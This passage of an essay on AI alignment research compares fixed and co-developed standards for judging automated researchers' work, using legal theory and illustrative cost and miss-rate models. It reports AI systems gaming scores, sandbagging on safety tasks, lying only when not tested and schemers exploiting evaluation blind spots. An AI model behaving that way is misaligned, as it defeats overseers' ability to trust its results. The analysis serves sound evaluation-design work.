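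5. After each change, the laboratory scores every stored transcript under both versions and keeps both rankings.
6. At the end, the best method and the best method of a clearly different kind go to the sealed set, each tested at the 2.5% level. If the untrained model lies in 40% of scenarios and a method cuts this to 25%, about 185 scenarios per model give an 80% chance of detecting it.

At six minutes per transcript, testing one new version of the rubric at each scheduled point takes 76 hours, and the random checks take another 12. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, those 88 hours cost $13,200. Model usage for the five agents, at about $4 an hour each, costs $960. Neither figure includes computing, or the days needed to write the sealed scenarios and grade the old rubric's verdicts on the same material.

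The procedure would catch most of the shortcuts that earlier automated researchers took, along with many errors in the rubric. It would not catch a model that recognises all the scenarios as tests and lies only in real use. OpenAI has found that models get better at recognising tests, and open and sealed sets written in the same office will probably share features that reveal them as tests. The outsiders' lying models help only if they, too, were trained to behave well when watched.

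The test also doesn't cover lies about things that only the model knows, because every scenario supplies its facts. It doesn't cover deception that develops over days of work either, because each transcript must be short enough for a person to read in six minutes. If the judge, the rubric's writers and the people who read the 60 transcripts all mistake a technically true but misleading answer for an honest one, the procedure can still produce good scores on every measure.

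## When each strategy is the better choice

The combined procedure in the lying example takes about 88 hours of expert time per research question. A laboratory with hundreds of questions can't spend that much time on each, so it will have to use either a fixed standard or a co-developed one for most of its research.

### What the choice depends on

A fixed standard becomes outdated over time, so its usefulness depends heavily on how soon capable automated researchers arrive. Criteria written today will still be fairly recent if those researchers are six months away, but if they are three years away, the criteria will have to judge systems unlike any their writers knew.

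Standards become outdated faster in some subjects than in others. The benchmarks of general ability with clear dates lasted 3 to 18 months before someone announced or corrected a serious fault. Chen and colleagues note that people have to choose alignment benchmarks again for each model as the tasks get easier, so these benchmarks may last only one model generation. Their August study also did not test whether a model keeps its improvement through long training on other tasks. A method can meet a criterion and still leave a model that would fail it after the next stage of training.

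Criteria fixed in advance are more valuable when they are used often, because software can apply them with almost no human effort. The agents in that study proposed 1,601 methods, and a person who spent six minutes on each would need 160 hours to read them once. But every score reveals a little information about the hidden data, so frequent use also makes part of the standard less reliable.

Wrongly accepting a result wastes an experiment in a trial with a small model, but in an overall safety assessment it could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. Higher stakes multiply the difference between the two strategies' error rates, which justifies more effort on whichever standard misses less, but they do not in themselves favour either strategy. Stakes also affect when to begin revising criteria. Reviewers who start with the work of weak systems make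 many of their mistakes while the consequences are small, and they lose this advantage if they start after the systems have become dangerous.

The last factor is whether an hour of human work now is worth more than an hour of much cheaper AI work later. If agents will soon write good test scenarios for a question people have already chosen, an expert who writes scenarios today is doing work that will cost much less next year. But if agents will still be bad at choosing the question, the expert should work on that now, because the same experts will later have far more AI-produced research to judge.

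### Rules and open norms in law

Lawmakers have a similar choice, which the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) analysed in *Rules Versus Standards*. A legislature can publish a list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and let courts decide afterwards which ones qualify. Kaplow calls the list a rule and the general ban a standard. "Open norm" is a less confusing name for the general ban, because a laboratory's standard can contain criteria of either kind.

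A rule costs more to write, since someone has to study the substances in advance. An open norm costs more each time anyone uses it, because companies have to predict what a court will decide and the court has to investigate. People also find it easier to obey a rule, as they can learn cheaply what it requires before they act. Leaving that benefit aside, a rule is cheaper overall when

*n* × *s* > *F*

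where *F* is the extra cost of writing it, *s* is the saving each time someone applies it and *n* is the number of times that happens. In a later encyclopedia entry, Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of dry-cleaning fluids. Many small businesses dispose of them, and none could easily study their effects alone, so the government should specify the permitted methods in advance. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the study may never repay its cost.

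If criteria precise enough for software take 200 expert hours to write, and a person can judge one report in six minutes, the criteria save time overall after 2,000 reports. A human team might need years to write that many. The agents in the August study would need less than a month at their pace, even if the ten failures were studied one after another. Kaplow's analysis therefore favours settling more in advance as agents take over more of the research, provided the work is repetitive enough for one set of criteria to cover it.

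Developing a standard on weaker systems is closer to setting precedent than to adopting an open norm, which leaves everything to later judgement. When a court's reasoning in one case binds later courts, an open norm partly becomes a rule. The same happens when reviewers find a flaw in a weak agent's report and write a criterion that the next system must meet.

Kaplow is sceptical about waiting for precedent. Until the court decides, everyone goes without the guidance that a rule would have given. The main gain from waiting is information, but a court gets very little because it sees only the cases that happen to arrive, and a study at the outset might have taught it more. A laboratory that reads hundreds of reports is in a better position than a court, but the case for early study still applies. It can run weak agents on tasks with known answers and collect their failures, instead of waiting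 for the same failures to turn up in real research.

He also argues that rules need not be permanent. Legislatures write tax codes in great detail and revise them often. The prospect of revision makes a rule less valuable, but people still benefit from its guidance in the meantime. A laboratory that expects its criteria to be out of date in a year therefore has reason to put less effort into writing them, but it has reason to write none only if a year's use is worth less than the effort.

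Every revision of a standard raises the question of what to do about earlier decisions, and Kaplow's discussion of retroactive law helps answer it. If the government learns that a product was dangerous all along, he argues, it should usually hold makers liable for past sales too, so that future makers have a reason to consider safety. If a substance becomes harmful only because farmers have introduced a new kind of crop, past use did no harm and there is no reason to penalise it. A laboratory that finds a mistake in its test should likewise regrade everything that passed. If the test stopped working because newer models recognise it, results about older models that did not recognise it can stand, but they cannot support claims about the newer ones.

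Part of Kaplow's analysis does not carry over to automated researchers, because he mostly considers people who want to know what the law requires so that they can obey it. He notes that detail can backfire with fraud, such as tax evasion, because it helps people see how to get round the law. Automated researchers that optimise against a score are often in a similar position to tax evaders. Knowing the question is enough for an agent to do useful work, and knowing the exact scoring formula also lets it work out how to raise the score without doing the work. In the third run that Arcadia Impact described, the agents raised their scores this way each time the researchers changed the weights.

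A decision to accept research for a safety assessment is also more like granting a licence than punishing a past act. Kaplow observes that with licences the difference between settling the law early and settling it late may disappear, because the decision comes before the activity either way. That removes one of the main arguments for rules, that they guide conduct. Rules still save effort by deciding a whole class of cases at once, and they still protect against judges who choose their criteria after seeing which result they like. This protection matters more in a laboratory than in Kaplow's examples, because a laboratory often judges its own products.

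Contracts, like both strategies, leave some situations uncovered, because two parties cannot write down what should happen in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem with the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do. Human contracts work despite their gaps because outside institutions, such as courts and shared customs, supply the missing terms.

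A fixed standard has the same kind of gaps, but its writers can plan for them by naming a judge to fill them and specifying what the judge should rely on. For example, the criterion that required a comparison with an established method did not cover tuning. A judge who relied on ordinary research practice would have rejected the report that tuned only the new method, without anyone rewriting the criterion. This works where researchers share firm customs. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples and few experts, so it has fewer such customs, and a judge who fills a gap may only be adding a personal opinion. Researchers in a field without firm customs have to learn more from actual cases.

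### An illustrative model

A small model shows how the arrival date and the lifespan of a standard interact. Nobody has measured its numbers, which are only an illustration. Suppose a fixed standard misses 10% of bad results when it is new and gradually gets worse until it misses 50%. The distance to 50% halves every 12 months, so that after *t* months the standard misses

50% − 40% × 2^(−*t* / 12)

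A co-developed standard misses 25% throughout, because its shared blind spots are there from the start and reviewers keep correcting the rest.

| Months since people wrote the fixed standard | Fixed standard misses | Co-developed standard misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% |
| 6 | 22% | 25% |
| 12 | 30% | 25% |
| 24 | 40% | 25% |
| 36 | 45% | 25% |

The two strategies work equally well if capable automated researchers are about eight months away. A laboratory that expects them in six months should write fixed criteria now. If it expects them in two years, a standard written today would let through 40% of the bad results by then, so the laboratory would do better to develop one in rounds, or to wait and write a fixed one shortly before it needs it.

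The answer is sensitive to both guesses. This table gives the number of months until the fixed standard loses its lead:

| Half-life of the fixed standard | Co-developed misses 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 months | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 24 months | 5 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 48 |

Doubling the half-life doubles the time before the fixed standard falls behind. The co-developed standard's miss rate matters just as much, and laboratories know even less about it, because reviewers don't count the errors they share with the systems they judge. If that miss rate is 50% or more, the fixed standard never falls behind.

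Most laboratories also cannot predict closely when capable systems will arrive. If the systems will arrive in either 6 or 24 months, fixing the standard today is better only if the earlier date has a probability above 82%. At even odds, a standard fixed today would miss 31% on average.

A laboratory benefits more from the fixed standard if it uses it from the first day. Averaged over the whole period of use, the fixed standard stays ahead for about 18 months, because the good early months make up for some of the bad later ones. If the laboratory could issue an equally good new version every 12 months, it would miss an average of 21% and never need the co-developed standard. But the people who write the second version will have seen what went wrong with the first, so that version is already partly co-developed.

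The 10% miss rate may also be too low. EvalGen's checks missed 27% of the bad product descriptions, and SWE-bench Verified was flawed from the start. If a new fixed standard misses 20%, its lead lasts three months instead of eight, and if it misses 25%, it never has a lead.

The co-developed standard benefits most from the assumption that its miss rate stays constant. The rate could rise, because strong systems can make mistakes that weak ones cannot and because reviewers' criteria may drift. If it rises by half a percentage point a month, the fixed standard keeps its lead for almost 14 months. If it rises by a full point a month, the co-developed standard never catches up. So the case for revising criteria in rounds depends on reviewers finding new failures in each round. If they stop finding any, they may not be looking hard enough.

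Whether a co-developed standard is worth its upkeep depends on how many results it judges and how much they matter. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, 200 of them bad. After 24 months, the fixed standard lets through 80 of the bad results and the co-developed one lets through 50. If keeping the co-developed standard up to date costs $13,200, the price of the expert time in the lying example, each of the 30 avoided mistakes costs $440. That is worth paying for almost any result that a safety assessment relies on. With only ten results, two of them bad, the same spending avoids 0.3 mistakes on average, at $44,000 per mistake. It could still be worth paying if the decision to deploy a model depends on one of the ten results.

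Where a wrong acceptance would be very harmful, the laboratory can require results to pass both standards. If the standards' mistakes were independent, a bad result would pass both 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of the time after two years. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, about 21% of bad results would pass both, only slightly fewer than the 25% that would pass the co-developed standard alone. Requiring both would also reject more good results, up to 20% if each standard rejects 10%.

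### Where people think human effort should go

Few writers on automated alignment research explicitly discuss this choice. They write instead about what people should work on, and several conclude that it should be measurement.

Wen and colleagues conclude from their weak-to-strong experiment that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They say people should look for measures that agents can optimise against without overfitting. They add that time researchers spend on well-specified problems is time they can't spend on vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more. This supports assigning people to evaluation, but it doesn't settle whether they should finish the evaluations before the agents start. Their own experience supports both strategies. The 2023 formula worked well with agents that did not exist when its designers chose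 it, but people could choose the data only after watching the agents work.

Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar priority from the order in which he expects different kinds of work to be automated. He sees little reason to speed up the automation of alignment experiments, because the skills involved overlap heavily with those needed for capabilities research, which companies are automating anyway. But if experiments become easy to run in large numbers before good conceptual work can be automated, it becomes more valuable to specify which numbers the experiments should measure or improve. This comes close to an argument for writing measures early.

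He also warns that people might become better at reasoning about which training set-ups lead to aligned systems than at measuring alignment, a possibility the model leaves out. Optimising for the best available measures could then produce a less aligned system than following people's best guess about how to train one. If this is true in some area of research, the laboratory should not let agents optimise against any standard there, fixed or co-developed, although it could still use one to look for obvious failures.

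*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a forum post from late November, calls for many more such measures. It argues that companies improve their models at capabilities research by turning more and more of that research into tasks with a numerical score, and that safety research needs the same. Several benchmarks cover parts of safety research, and at least two small companies sell such tasks, but no large, popular benchmark covers all of it. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to choose which measures are worth improving. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

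The proposed benchmark would evaluate automated researchers more than their research, which would help a laboratory decide which model to trust with which task. It might also reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because a model that is good at everything except safety research would stand out. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. A standard for accepting results does not protect against this, because it cannot be applied to good ideas the model withholds. But frmsaul also hopes that companies will compete on the benchmark, which would lead them to train on similar tasks. A popular public benchmark would therefore probably stay useful for less time than a private one.

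The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* compares the two strategies and recommends continually creating and updating benchmarks, with help from capable and trustworthy AI systems. It argues that people probably can't write a benchmark now that will work for all future systems. For example, people could test whether a superhuman model cheats by planting weaknesses in a task and seeing whether the model exploits them, but the weaknesses would have to be superhumanly complex and realistic.

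It also suggests that automated researchers may one day do a year's worth of today's alignment research in a day, which would make much present work on methods pointless. It treats benchmarks as an exception, because making a good one takes deep understanding and philosophical thought that may be hard to automate. If benchmarks go out of date quickly, though, one made today will be of little use when the fast researchers arrive, however hard it was to make. The understanding that people gain while making it may last longer, and would help them write the next one.

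David Africa thinks the exception will probably hold for at least 18 months. In his view, AI can suggest ways to make a vague concern precise, but it cannot yet replace human judgement of whether the precise version captures the concern. He wants funders to support senior researchers with good taste instead of people who mainly carry out projects. METR found in November that its staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, which supports his view, though the finding comes from a single task.

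Wen and colleagues give taste less weight than Africa does. They argue that if good taste just means picking directions that turn out well, a laboratory may need only a wide variety of attempts. An idea can sound elegant and still do worse than a simple one. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two concern different decisions. Once a measure exists, agents can try many methods and compare their scores, and taste saves some time. Africa is writing about choosing the measure, when there is no score to correct a bad decision.

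Other writers hope that AI systems will help with the judging too. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike argued that people do not have to solve alignment once and for all, and can aim instead for a system that helps them find better alignment techniques. Carlsmith develops this idea, arguing that people should first automate the research that experiments or formal proofs can check. The resulting AI agents can then do a huge amount of work on evaluation methods, such as ways for AI systems to help people judge difficult work, and tests of whether good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. With better evaluation methods, people can move on to automating conceptual research.

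Carlsmith's order of work also implies an order for standards. The checkable research comes first, and people can write criteria for it in advance. What they learn from it can then shape criteria for the rest, while the agents are still too weak for mistakes to do much harm. He adds that people need stricter evaluation if the systems may be scheming, because a schemer picks the errors that the evaluation will miss. If a schemer can learn what each standard overlooks, every miss rate in the model is too low. A standard that the schemer has helped to develop is also more exposed than one it has never seen.

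A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that training a system to impress reviewers also rewards strategies that fool them, so judging research is not really easier than doing it. The weak-to-strong study offers some evidence against this, as Wen and colleagues report that they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But that problem had a hidden numerical score and methods that people could follow, and they expect ideas that are hard to verify if agents optimise only for results. The objection is therefore strongest for research that has no score, where a co-developed standard would depend entirely on reviewers whom the agents have learned to please.

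### The choice by kind of research

For "number go up" work, people can state the measure precisely and agents will produce thousands of attempts, so Kaplow's arithmetic and the danger of choosing criteria afterwards both favour a fixed standard. That standard needs a new version about once per model generation. In normal science, criteria are harder to write before anyone has seen the reports. Revising them is also safer there, because new experiments can show that a criterion has drifted.

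Conceptual research provides the least evidence for revising standards, because experts often disagree and no experiment can show which of them is right. People may still learn something from trying out criteria for it, as long as they do not train agents on those criteria. In the overall safety assessment, the acceptable level of risk is better fixed in advance, because it is a decision about values that people can make before any results exist, and a developer under commercial pressure has the most to gain from changing it later. The methods for combining evidence are still too immature to fix in advance.

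| Kind of research | Better choice | Settle in advance | Keep revising | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" work, such as lowering the rate of flattery | Fixed standard, with a new version for each model generation | Measure, pass mark, hidden data, treatment of cheating | Open test data, after each new shortcut | Scores bunch near the top, or models recognise the tests |
| Normal science, such as explaining why a model misbehaves | Co-developed standard | Question, planted mistakes, dates for revisions | Criteria for a sound experiment and a fair comparison | Reviewers stop finding new kinds of error |
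| Conceptual research, such as threat models | Co-developed standard, for advice only | Which qualities count most | Almost everything else | Someone finds an experiment that can test the claim |
| Choosing measures for agents to improve | Co-developed standard, with people deciding | The property that the measure stands for | The measure itself | Agents' measures predict real behaviour better than people's do |
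| Overall safety assessment | Fixed limit on risk, co-developed methods | Acceptable risk, who decides, what happens if evidence is missing | Ways of combining linked evidence | Several results turn out to rest on one untested assumption |
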